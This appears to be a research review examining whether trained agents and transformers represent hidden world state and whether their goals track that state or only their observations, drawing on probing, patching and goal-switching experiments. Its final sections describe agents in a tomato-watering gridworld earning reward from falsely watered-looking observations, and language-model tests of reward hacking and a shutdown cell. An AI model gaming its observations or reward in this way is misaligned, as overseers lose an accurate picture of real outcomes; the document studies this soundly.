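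In one environment, one of two slot machines always pays 1 and the other never pays. Over ten pulls, both agents averaged 9.5, the average for guessing once and then always choosing correctly. In the other environment, the goal is at one end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it in the first episode and walked straight to it in the second. Alver and Precup conclude that the first agent's memory acts as a belief about which task it is facing.

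This conclusion is too strong, because the first agent also received its last action and reward as input. With the slot machines, an agent with no memory could earn 9.5 by repeating a choice that was rewarded and switching after one that was not. In the corridor, an agent without memory could keep walking in the direction of its last step and turn round only at an end without the goal, provided it still receives its last action when a new episode begins. So although we would expect equal scores from an agent with the right belief, an agent without one could also achieve them.

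In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) ran a more demanding test in virtual copies of real houses. Their agents cannot see, hear or touch anything. At each step an agent receives the coordinates of its goal and its own position and direction relative to where it started, but the walls are hidden from it. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

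In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time, about as often as an earlier agent with a depth camera, but their routes were less direct. On a measure that gives 100% for always taking the shortest route and 0 for a failed attempt, they scored 62.9%, compared with 83.0% for the agent with the camera. The blind agents spent most of their time following walls. They had also learned to detect collisions, presumably from forward steps that moved them less than usual. A linear probe applied to their memory identified whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy.

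The agents depended on their memories. When Wijmans and colleagues limited an agent's memory to the latest observation, it almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. An agent trained with a full memory might do badly with a shortened one just because it is unfamiliar, so the researchers also trained agents with a fixed limit from the start. Even with 256 steps, the longest limit the researchers could feasibly train with, these agents did worse than an agent with no limit.

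Wijmans and colleagues tested what the memories contained by giving them to other agents. A first agent found its way from a starting point to a goal. A second agent of the same design then started from the same point with a copy of the first agent's final memory. The second agent had learned to navigate with such memories, but its training did not change the first agent.

With the transferred memory, the second agent scored 85.0% on its routes, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. This 22-point gain overstates the value of the memory, because second agents with an empty memory also did better than the first agent, likely in part because they attempted only the routes it had completed. The transferred memory improved on the empty one by 13 points. A memory from an untrained network that the researchers had led along the same path was no better than an empty one, whereas with the slot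 machines a random network's memory was useful.

The transferred memories helped as much on the way back from the goal as on the way there, so they contained more than a list of moves to repeat. The second agent skipped detours and sometimes cut through areas the first agent had never entered. On routes where the first agent had done worse than average, the second agent's path averaged 32 centimetres from the nearest point on the first agent's path on the way to the goal, and 55 centimetres on the way back.

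Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan of the areas near the agent's path. On a standard measure of overlap with the true plan, it scored 32.5% using memories from trained agents and 12.5% using memories from untrained ones. Some of the detail in the plans came from the decoder itself, a large network that had learned what houses usually look like. But it could learn this just as well when given untrained agents' memories, so the difference in scores must come from the agents' training.

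The transfer experiment resembles activation patching because researchers put one network's memory into another and observe a change in behaviour. It shows that the memory contains a layout that a similar network can learn to use, but not that the first agent uses the layout in the same way. Researchers could test that by altering the record of one wall in the first agent's memory and seeing whether the agent changes its route.

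In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) built an agent that had to act on its own predictions. The agent must swing up and balance a pole hanging from a cart it controls. At each step, it sees the real position and speed of the cart and pole only with probability p. Otherwise, a model network produces a substitute from the previous observation and action, and the part of the agent that chooses actions cannot tell the two apart. Freeman and colleagues trained both parts together on reward, so the model was never directly optimized to match real observations.

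The agent still learned the task when it saw only 10% of the real observations, and about half the time when it saw 5%. To check whether the model had captured how the pole moves, the researchers trained new agents entirely inside the model and then tested them on the real cart. Some of these agents could swing the pole up and balance it for a short time.

The following table shows how far these studies go towards four of the six tests.

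| Study | A probe can read hidden state from memory | Training put it there | It updates correctly on new evidence | It drives action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambrechts and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly: it matches beliefs throughout an episode | Not tested |
| Hennig and colleagues | Yes | Yes, compared with ordinary random networks | Yes, in its timing | The networks do not act |
| Mikulik and colleagues | Yes | Often unclear for slot machines | Yes | Not tested |
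| Kuo and colleagues | Yes | Unclear from decoding alone | Yes, most closely with prediction training | Not tested |
| Singh and colleagues | Partly: direction, and summaries of past smells | Not tested | Not tested | Correlation only |
| Alver and Precup | Not tested | Not tested | Only in behaviour | Not tested |
| Wijmans and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Partly: in a second agent |
| Freeman and colleagues | Partly: the model's predictions are rough | Yes, when real observations are rare | Not tested | Yes, by design |

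None of the studies ran the other two tests, of whether the memory separates the world from the sensor and whether the agent's evaluation of outcomes depends on the state it represents. Hennig and colleagues came closest to running the second. In the interval after an odour, their networks' predictions of reward change even though the observation stays the same. But the network also observes the reward, so a prediction about reward is also a prediction about observations.

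### What training keeps and what it drops

Reward training tends to preserve information about the hidden variables that reward depends on. When Lambrechts and colleagues added randomly drifting variables with no effect on reward, the memory lost information about them and gained information about the relevant ones. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. With four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, however, the memory still held more bits about them than about the maze, because they contained much more information to begin with.

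The navigators' memories were selective too. In a sample of 216 routes, 62% included at least one detour that roughly formed a loop, and the average detour took 101 steps. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to recover an agent's earlier positions, and the decoders were less accurate for positions on these detours. The detours did not lead to the goal, so the agent had no further use for them.

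What an agent has to remember also depends on what varies during training. In another experiment, Wijmans and colleagues trained agents in a single house with fixed coordinates. These agents took nearly the shortest route every time without following walls, but failed every time in a new house. They did not need to work out the layout during an episode, because it never changed and training could build the routes into the weights. A researcher who looked for a map only in such an agent's memory might miss information about the house stored in its weights.

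An agent also has less need to remember what it can see. Wijmans and colleagues got mixed results when they tried to decode floor plans from an agent with a depth camera. The trained network scored slightly lower than an untrained one on overlap (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to free and blocked space (61.8% against 53.1%). The researchers suggest that an agent with a camera may need only a rough plan because it can fill in the details by looking.

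Freeman and colleagues found the same pattern with the cart. Their agent did not learn a useful model when it received real observations often, and when it received them rarely, its model was accurate mainly for the difficult part of the task. In one model, for example, the pole balanced at a slant. This error did little harm because a nearly upright pole is easy to balance and an occasional real observation is enough to correct the agent. They also showed mathematically that a controller designed for the wrong physics can often keep a real pole balanced.

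But training does not reliably remove useless information. The networks that Mikulik and colleagues studied seem to have kept the order of events even when it didn't matter. Such details may survive because they do no harm, whereas random drift can disturb an agent's estimates and is therefore more likely to be suppressed. Even harmful information can survive. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) reports that agents with memory sometimes attach value to irrelevant parts of their history, and that this can lead them to choose worse actions.

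This pattern means that training should preserve the lamp agent's information about the lamp under either goal as long as the lens stays clear. The memories could differ once the agent can tape the photograph over the lens. After taping it, an agent rewarded for frames has no further use for information about the lamp, so training may let that information fade. If a trained agent stopped tracking the lamp whenever it taped the lens, this would be evidence against a goal about the lamp. Continued tracking would be weaker evidence for such a goal, because networks often retain information they don't need.

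## Transformers trained to predict sequences: what their activations contain

Most of the evidence on whether transformers represent hidden state comes from networks that only make predictions, with no rewards or actions. Such a network reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Researchers can generate the training sequences from a process with a hidden state, so they know the correct belief about that state after every token and can look for it in the network's activations.

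### A fractal of beliefs

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) started this line of research. Its main example is a process with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, one for each state. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and changes to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state produces its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the others with 0.075. The lamp would behave like this if it occasionally switched among three colours and the camera reported the right colour 85% of the time.

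An observer who gives the three states equal probability and then sees A updates to probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If B comes next, the probabilities become about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. Seeing B before A instead gives about 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05, because recent evidence counts for more when the state can change.

A belief about which of three states holds can be represented as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for equal belief in all three. Seeing token A moves every point of the triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle near the A corner. Tokens B and C do the same at their corners, and the three smaller triangles leave a gap in the middle. After two tokens there are nine possible triangles, three inside each of the first three, and after ten tokens there are 59,049. The beliefs an observer can reach after a long sequence therefore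 form a fractal, a shape with similar detail at every scale.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict this process from at most ten tokens. At each position, a transformer has a vector called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Here the vector a had 64 numbers. The researchers looked for the weights W and constants c that best predicted the three belief probabilities b:

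b ≈ Wa + c

When they plotted the predicted beliefs, the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, and it remained when they fitted W and c on 20% of the data and tested them on the rest. A flexible enough fit might produce a fractal from any 64 numbers, so they also repeated the fit with the beliefs shuffled, pairing each sequence with another sequence's belief. This fit placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

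However, the result does not show that the network represents the hidden state rather than just its prediction of the next token. In this process, if b₁ is the belief in the first state, the probability that the next token is A is about 0.114 + 0.659 b₁. The same rule holds for the other two tokens, so the three token probabilities determine the belief, and vice versa. A probe would therefore find the belief in a network trained to output those probabilities, even if the network represented only its prediction.

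A second process in the same study helps distinguish whether the network represents beliefs about the hidden state or only next-token predictions. It produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. Someone who knows that a new group is about to start and someone who has just seen its first bit both give the next bit a 50% chance of being 1, but they have different beliefs about what comes later. The process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the network's representations of each pair of belief states. These distances closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched those between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

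Shai and colleagues found this arrangement only when they joined the activations of all the layers. The final layer doesn't need it, because by then only the next token matters. Training didn't have to produce this arrangement, since a transformer later built by hand predicts the same process perfectly without representing the beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the trained network uses the beliefs it represents.

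Both experiments concern hidden states only as far as they affect future tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences, and they expect a network to track the smallest. Beliefs about that process's state contain what the past reveals about future tokens, as a predictive state representation does. A model that predicts frames would learn the same thing from either the steady or the flickering lamp described earlier.

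### Beliefs about several things at once

A goal about the lamp requires a representation of the lamp itself, not just of the whole building. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) examines whether networks separate the parts of their world in this way. Suppose a building has five independent lamps, each red, green or blue. A single belief about all 243 combinations takes 242 numbers, since the last probability follows from the others. Five separate beliefs take only two numbers each, or ten in total, and lose no information if the evidence about one lamp never depends on another.

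The researchers built a process from five parts with these dimensions. At each step, the process combined the outputs of all five parts into one of 432 tokens, and nothing about a token showed that it had parts. After training, 11 dimensions of the residual stream accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. Representing five separate beliefs would take 10 dimensions, while representing a single joint belief would take 135. The result was similar in networks with a residual stream of 480 numbers, more than enough for the joint belief.

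They then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are noise, so the beliefs about the five parts become correlated, and representing them separately loses information. Networks still started with representations of about ten dimensions, even though this made their predictions worse, and added more dimensions only later in training. This suggests that training favours separate representations. But in all these processes, the belief about each part corresponds exactly to a prediction of that part's next output. The experiment therefore shows how networks organise such information, but not whether they hold beliefs that go beyond the next token.

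*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to two simulated agents that respond to each other. One has three internal states and the other has two, and each one's output changes the probabilities that govern the other. A transformer was trained only on their joint outputs, in sequences of eight tokens. Linear probes then recovered separate beliefs about the two agents with R² of at least 0.992.

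The researchers also tested whether the network's predictions depended on these beliefs. They fitted a matrix E that predicts activations from beliefs. They then added E(b′ − b) to the residual stream after the last layer to replace the belief b about one agent with a belief b′ from another sequence. They left the belief about the other agent unchanged and calculated what an ideal predictor would expect given the new pair of beliefs.

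They measured the distance between predictions with the KL divergence, which sums p log(p/q) over the possible outcomes, where p and q are the probabilities the two predictions assign to each outcome. It is zero only if the predictions are identical. By this measure, the edit moved the network's output about 98% of the way to the ideal prediction. Replacing the belief with a mixture of the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions, as expected if the output depends continuously on the belief.

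Ehrlich and colleagues report that predicting activations from beliefs was crucial for choosing the direction of the edit. This was because they found that probes, which predict beliefs from activations, sometimes picked out small variations that tracked the belief but had little effect on the output.

The edits did not always work. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the two-state agent with another two-state process that produces one of its tokens only when it resets. In one arrangement, edits closed 74% of the gap for the three-state agent and 90% for the new process. When the two swapped places in the loop, an edit closed 69% of the gap for the new process. Editing its three-state partner gave −41%, meaning the output ended up further from the target than with no edit. Removing the part of the edit that disturbed the other belief raised this to only 14%. The two encodings also overlapped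 substantially in loops where editing worked, so overlap doesn't explain the failure. The researchers leave the cause open.

The successful edits are also limited as evidence. An edit to the output of a transformer's last layer can change the next prediction, but it cannot show that the network builds later beliefs on earlier ones, because later positions never read that output.

In a separate experiment with two five-state agents, hiding one agent's outputs from the network raised the number of dimensions needed to represent the correct beliefs from about 8 to about 22. An observer who can't see one agent's outputs has to consider combinations of the two agents' states, so beliefs about one agent can't be kept separate from beliefs about the other. In all ten comparisons, the trained networks' activations also took up more dimensions when one agent's outputs were hidden. An agent with a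 poor view of its surroundings might therefore represent the lamp only in combination with other things.

### What an untrained transformer provides

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, found much less reason to credit training. X trained small transformers on three versions of a process with four hidden states and six tokens. The transition probabilities were the same in each version, but the tokens revealed the state clearly, moderately or poorly. Three of the four states produced their most likely token 72% to 78% of the time in the clear version and 22% to 25% of the time in the poor one.

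Probes read the correct beliefs from the trained networks, with R² falling from 0.925 to 0.849 to 0.777 as the observations got worse. X then applied the same kind of probe to untrained transformers and to a plain list of the last four tokens. The errors in the table below are KL divergences, so lower is better.

| | Clear | Medium | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decoding the belief** | | | |
| Trained network | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 |
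| Untrained network | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 |
| Last four tokens | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.0004 |
| **Recovering the transitions** | | | |
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Last four tokens | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| **Forcing a state** | | | |
| No edit | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Correct state | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
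| Wrong state | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

The untrained networks did about as well as the trained ones, and the last four tokens did better than both. The hidden state changes quickly in this process, so old evidence soon loses its value and the latest tokens contain most of what matters. As in untrained recurrent networks, random weights preserve enough of these inputs for a probe to use. (The errors are smallest with poor observations only because the correct beliefs hardly move there.)

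The transition test is more demanding than checking whether a belief can be read from the activations. X sorted the activations into four groups of nearby points and matched each group to a hidden state. On new sequences, X counted how often each group followed each of the others and compared these frequencies with the true transition probabilities. With clear observations, both trained and untrained networks came much closer to the true probabilities than random labels did. Training made a clear difference only with medium observations, where it reduced the error from 0.271 to 0.221. With poor observations, the trained networks did no better than random labels. The pattern was similar with a second set of transition probabilities.

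To test whether the groups affect predictions, X replaced the activation at one position with the centre of the group for a chosen state and compared the output with the token probabilities for that state. With clear and medium observations, the right group moved the output closer to those probabilities and the wrong one moved it slightly further away. With poor observations, the right and wrong groups both moved it closer, by almost the same amount.

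X also swapped in activations from other sequences, which avoids creating activations that never occur naturally. Replacements from a different group changed the output more than replacements from the same group did, by 0.227 nats with clear observations, 0.072 with medium and 0.002 with poor. Both kinds of replacement took place after the last layer, like the edits by Ehrlich and colleagues.

A network can fail the transition test and still have beliefs. When observations are poor, even the correct beliefs stay near their long-run average and change gradually, so they do not form four separate groups. X likewise interprets the failure as evidence against a discrete-state description, which leaves open a smooth representation of belief. The forcing test also has little chance of succeeding here, because the four states produce nearly the same tokens.

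### Reconciling the two results

Ehrlich and colleagues report that probes recover beliefs almost perfectly after training, while X finds that training barely improves recovery. Part of the difference comes from what each compares. In one of Ehrlich and colleagues' arrangements, probes recovered both beliefs with R² of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 after. Judged by R² alone, the untrained network already had most of the information, which is consistent with X. But across their two main arrangements, training made the part of the belief that the probe couldn't explain 40 to 280 times smaller, and that part contains the fine detail of the fractal.

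The amount of training also differed greatly. Ehrlich and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps, each with 25,000 new sequences, and in most runs the predictions came within a few thousandths of a nat of the best possible. X used 1,200 sequences and stopped training once predictions came within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible. This tolerance is too loose for the condition with poor observations. Given X's probabilities, even knowing the hidden state at every step would improve next-token predictions by only about 0.019 nats over always giving the average frequencies of the six tokens. A network that ignored its input could have met the stopping rule, so the result for poor observations is weak evidence about what a fully trained network would contain.

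This explanation is less convincing when observations are clear, because there is far more to gain from the history. A better explanation is that recent tokens determine most of the belief, so training could have added little for the probe to detect.

An experiment could test these explanations by running both sets of measurements on one process. Researchers would vary how clearly the tokens reveal the state, and train each network until it achieved the same share of the possible improvement in prediction. They would then test whether the belief can be decoded more accurately from the trained network's activations than from an untrained network's activations or a list of recent tokens, especially when the decisive evidence is old. Finally, they would patch the part of the belief that depends on that old evidence. If the trained network passed these tests, X's controls would show only that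 the original task was too easy. If it failed, the accurate decoding in other studies would reflect recent tokens more than a belief the network maintains.

### Boards and hidden cards

In earlier work on board games, Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in Othello from the moves so far, without showing it a board. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) recounts that probes of the network's activations could recover which squares each side occupied. When Li and colleagues edited the activations to flip a square, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Their probes were nonlinear, but Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe also works if it labels pieces by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is.

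The board is a hidden state in the sense used here, because no single move reveals it. But the full list of moves determines the board exactly, so the correct belief about it is never uncertain.

Vafa and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can pass tests like these and still have an incoherent picture of the world. According to Ehrlich and colleagues, the measures Vafa and colleagues used come from a theorem about simple machines, which defines two histories as leading to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. In Othello, a coherent model should therefore allow the same moves from then on whenever two orders of play lead to the same board with the same player to move, and it should distinguish boards that allow different moves.

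If an agent expected different futures from the same board depending on how the game got there, it might also value that board differently. Its behaviour would then be hard to explain by a goal of reaching a particular state of the board. The recurrent networks that Mikulik and colleagues studied probably remembered the order of events even when it made no difference, but that is harmless if their output ignores the order.

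A network can also build an accurate representation and then lose it. Ehrlich and colleagues describe 2026 work by Pereira and Zuidema on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Models represented the puzzle accurately at first but did not maintain this representation as they reasoned step by step. Reinserting the earlier representation partly restored their performance.

Poker adds uncertainty because players can't see one another's cards. Kamel and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. The simulated players estimated their chances of winning and differed at random in how often they raised and bluffed.

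The researchers first decoded the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pairs. A linear probe identified it with about 80% accuracy and a two-layer probe with about 98%. They tested the probes on hands that neither the network nor the probes had trained on, limited the number of examples of common hands, and repeated the training with different random seeds. These controls rule out memorised games and make it harder for a probe to do well by always predicting a common hand. But a hand's rank depends only on the player's own cards and the cards on the table, all of which appear in the text. The two-layer probe may also have computed part of the answer itself from the individual cards.

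The second target was the player's chance of winning. For this test, Kamel and colleagues masked every other player's private cards. The two-layer probe's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those from simulations, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The information was strongest in the first few layers and faded in later ones.

Kamel and colleagues call this evidence of an internal belief about the hidden state of the game. That goes beyond their results, because a strong hand usually has a good chance of winning whatever the opponents hold. They did not decode the opponents' cards, and they report no comparison with an untrained network and no edits to the activations. A more direct test would use the betting. An opponent who raises heavily is more likely to have good cards, so a network that tracks hidden cards should shift its probabilities for them after a raise, even though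 no visible card has changed. The researchers suggest probing for the range of hands an opponent might hold, then editing that representation to see whether the predicted actions change.

### Hidden variables in ordinary language models

The small networks trained on artificial processes had little else to learn. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known hidden variable to readable English. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea shifted its activations in one of eight directions, each of which slightly changed its word choice. From one token to the next, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring.

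A smaller transformer trained on this text partly tracked the hidden direction. A linear probe recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and named the right direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made. Jerpelea also trained a network on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. This network had not learned about the ring, but it still reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52% on the original text. Most of the first network's R² therefore came from recognising each direction by its effect on the words. Only the remaining 0.08 could reflect knowledge of how the direction changes.

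The two networks differed more in how they arranged the eight directions. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction and tested how well the averages fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best for the network trained on the ring, but many other orders fitted better for the other network.

Large language models can also track a hidden process that they first encounter in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of them designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

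High R² values again need careful interpretation. The researchers ran the models on sequences in which each letter was independent of the others or depended only on the one before. Probes of the resulting activations could still recover much of the belief implied by the last several letters. The original sequences gave a better fit in most settings, and the size of the advantage tended to match the theoretical prediction. For two of the four families of process, the activations also contained more information about the belief than the correct next-letter probabilities could explain. The main comparisons do not include an untrained network.

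Balcells and colleagues also replaced the beliefs at the last few positions. Edits in the final third of the layers moved the output towards the prediction that the new belief implied, while inserting an unrelated belief did not. In most of the models, later layers tended to undo edits made to earlier ones. A transformer still has access to the original tokens after an edit, so the evidence against the new belief can still influence its output.

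The researchers acknowledge that their edits also change the next-letter prediction, which might account for the whole effect on the output. When they altered the belief without changing that prediction, they could detect the altered belief in later layers. It is still unknown whether it influenced the model's predictions of later letters.

### A predictor has nothing to pursue

These networks had no reward and did not need to act. Their training favours information about a hidden state only as far as it improves token prediction. Once the photograph covered the lens, information about the lamp would no longer help a network predict the lamp agent's frames, just as it would no longer help an agent get reward for "lit" frames.

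Even when a predictor tracks the lamp, engineers could build two agents with opposite goals on the same transformer, one to keep the lamp lit and one to keep it unlit, and both would use the same belief. The network that Ehrlich and colleagues trained represented the internal states of two agents but had no preference about what either did. Experiments on predictors can show what a transformer can represent, but what an agent wants depends on how it uses the representation to choose between outcomes, and a predictor makes no such choices.

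## Experiments on whether the goal depends on the represented state

An agent can track the lamp accurately and still care only about seeing frames that show it lit. To tell this goal apart from wanting the lamp itself to be lit, researchers have to change what the agent believes about the world, or what its sensors deliver, and see which of the two its choices follow. Some recent experiments look for goals inside agents that can see everything relevant. Others let agents tamper with their own observations, or give the agents false ones.

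### A grid with nothing hidden

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, in square grids 7 to 15 cells wide. The model has to reach a goal cell by the shortest route, one move at a time. At every step the prompt contains the whole grid as text, with "A" for the agent, "G" for the goal and "#" for a wall. The researchers chose this setting to keep memory and uncertainty from complicating the results.

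The model made an optimal move 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, but adding a useless key did. When the researchers placed a key in a grid without a door, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

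They then trained a probe to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. The probe predicts what a cell contains from the cell's coordinates and the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to reason. A two-layer probe was right for about 70% of cells overall and 75.7% in 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe in grids of that size. It usually found the agent and the goal but also put those labels on neighbouring cells, and it missed many walls. Its best guess for either position was off by less than two steps on average. After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while accuracy in decoding the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

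On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on these decoded maps. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

The other figures in the study weaken this conclusion. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were best moves on the decoded map, but 86.9% were best moves on the real grid. In the smallest grids, 86.6% of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were best moves on the real grid, while only 48.3% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were best moves on the map. In the largest grids the two figures were about equal. If the model were acting on the decoded map, the map should predict its moves better than the real grid does. The probe may be too inaccurate, or the model may be reading the grid straight from its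 prompt. The map explained more moves when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but adding candidates also makes more moves count as correct by chance.

They also tried activation patching. They changed the position of the agent or the goal in a second prompt so that a different move was correct, then copied activations from that run into the original one. Copying activations from a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, while copying them from all layers always did. When the same move was correct in both prompts, patching left it unchanged in all 144 cases, so the patches did not simply disrupt the model.

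Replacing the activity at the grid's own tokens in every layer is nearly the same as replacing the grid in the prompt, so success shows little more than that the model reads the grid. Replacing the activity at the token just before the answer may copy over a decision the other run had already made.

The prompt shows the whole grid, and the goal that the researchers found is a visible feature of it. The study therefore cannot distinguish a goal about the grid from a goal about the text. A model trying to stand on the goal cell would make the same moves as one trying to receive a prompt in which "A" has reached "G".

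The researchers also tried a version with fog, in which the model saw only cells within a radius of three and the goal stayed hidden until the model came near it. GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends, even with more reasoning. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, made much the same mistakes but did not walk into walls. The researchers left the fog for future work. Even this version would have tested memory only lightly, because cells stayed visible once the model had seen them.

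### Switching an agent's goal

Researchers can also try to change an agent's goal directly, without changing its beliefs. One such attempt used Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which an agent earns rewards for gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. A researcher trained a transformer with about five million weights on a billion steps of the game, then looked for goals in its activations. Linear probes predicted the next achievement, the next item the agent would gather or make, and the next square it would interact with.

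The probes on the agent's activations were accurate, but probes given only the raw observation did equally well, since what the agent sees and carries often makes its next move obvious. Pushing the activations in the directions the first probes had found did not redirect the agent either.

Changing the weights worked better. The researcher retrained copies of the agent for 50 million steps, each on a single new reward such as killing cows, mining coal or placing stone on water, and then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the retrained copy. Copying the weights for two rewards at once mostly produced an agent that pursued both.

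The researcher thinks these weights strengthen reflexes that suit particular goals, such as attacking a nearby cow, and do not redirect any long-term planning. The new goals concern things the agent can see or carry. None of the tests checks whether the agent looks for a cow that has walked out of view, which would begin to show that the goal depends on hidden state.

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, found that they could switch a network's goals by changing its activations. They trained networks to predict the actions and observations of expert agents that visit coloured cells in a set order. In one environment, a transformer observed a seven-by-seven grid with eight coloured cells and four walls. Each subgoal was a pair of colours to visit in turn. Every cell was visible, but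 the data did not label which subgoal the expert was pursuing.

A linear probe could read the expert's current subgoal from the transformer's activity, and it became more accurate as the expert's moves provided more evidence. To test whether the network could act on such a subgoal, the researchers kept the network fixed and trained one matrix U for each subgoal. Adding Ue to the activity e at a middle layer made the network head for the corresponding cells. When the researchers switched these matrices on in the right order, the network completed tasks with subgoals in new orders and in longer sequences than it had trained on. Such a matrix could hardly find a way round walls by itself, so the network must have done most of the navigation. Intervening worked best in the middle of the network, although the subgoal remained readable up to the last layer.

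The researchers then trained a second network, without any subgoal labels, to choose the interventions and decide when to change them. They used reinforcement learning on top of this network to choose among whole subgoals instead of single moves. The only reward came at the end of a complete sequence, which the original network had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of producing by sampling moves. The new method learned to succeed often, while ordinary fine-tuning and the other methods tested did not succeed within a million episodes.

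In these tasks, the grid does not show the expert's subgoal or which cells the agent has already visited, so the network has to infer both from the history. But the subgoals are to stand on visible coloured cells, and the displayed colours are always the real ones. The experiment therefore locates something that determines where the network goes, but does not show whether the network would prefer a real blue cell to one that only looks blue. Kobayashi and colleagues could test this by displaying false colours after the network had seen the true ones.

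### Tomatoes that only look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known task in which appearance and reality can differ. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. At each step, every tomato has a 3% chance of drying out, and the agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One cell contains a bucket. While the agent stands there, the bucket is over its head and all the tomatoes look watered to it, whatever their real condition.

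The researchers trained two standard reinforcement-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect a high reward from altered observations while the real tomatoes went dry.

This is what one would expect from training on f(o), a reward for the current observation. It is weaker evidence about an agent that knows what is happening to the tomatoes. A tomato that was wet t steps ago and has not been watered since is still wet with probability 0.97ᵗ, or about 22% after 50 steps. An agent with memory could track this decline while in the bucket. But A2C had no memory and Rainbow received only the last two steps, so neither could track the tomatoes during a long stay. The experiment therefore could not show whether an agent that did track them would still choose the bucket.

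Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could tell the bucket from an ingenious sprinkler. If all the tomatoes look watered as soon as it steps onto the bucket's cell, an agent with a goal about tomatoes might go there by mistake. They suggest giving agents information about the reward of states other than the current one, so that conflicts between sources can reveal a corrupted observation.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the same task. The observed reward counts tomatoes that look watered, while the hidden reward counts tomatoes that are actually watered.

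| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. But their prompts gave the models only the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves. The models received no goal or reward, so they could not know that the tomatoes were supposed to be watered or that tomatoes that looked watered earned reward. A model that reached the bucket by chance would produce the same kind of gap. Even GPT-5-mini earned only about a quarter of the observed reward that Çağatan and Zhao estimate is possible.

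Good scores can be just as misleading. In another of their tasks, a model scores well if it does not avoid a cell that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but its reasoning showed that it mistook the cell for an item to collect and deliberately walked into it.

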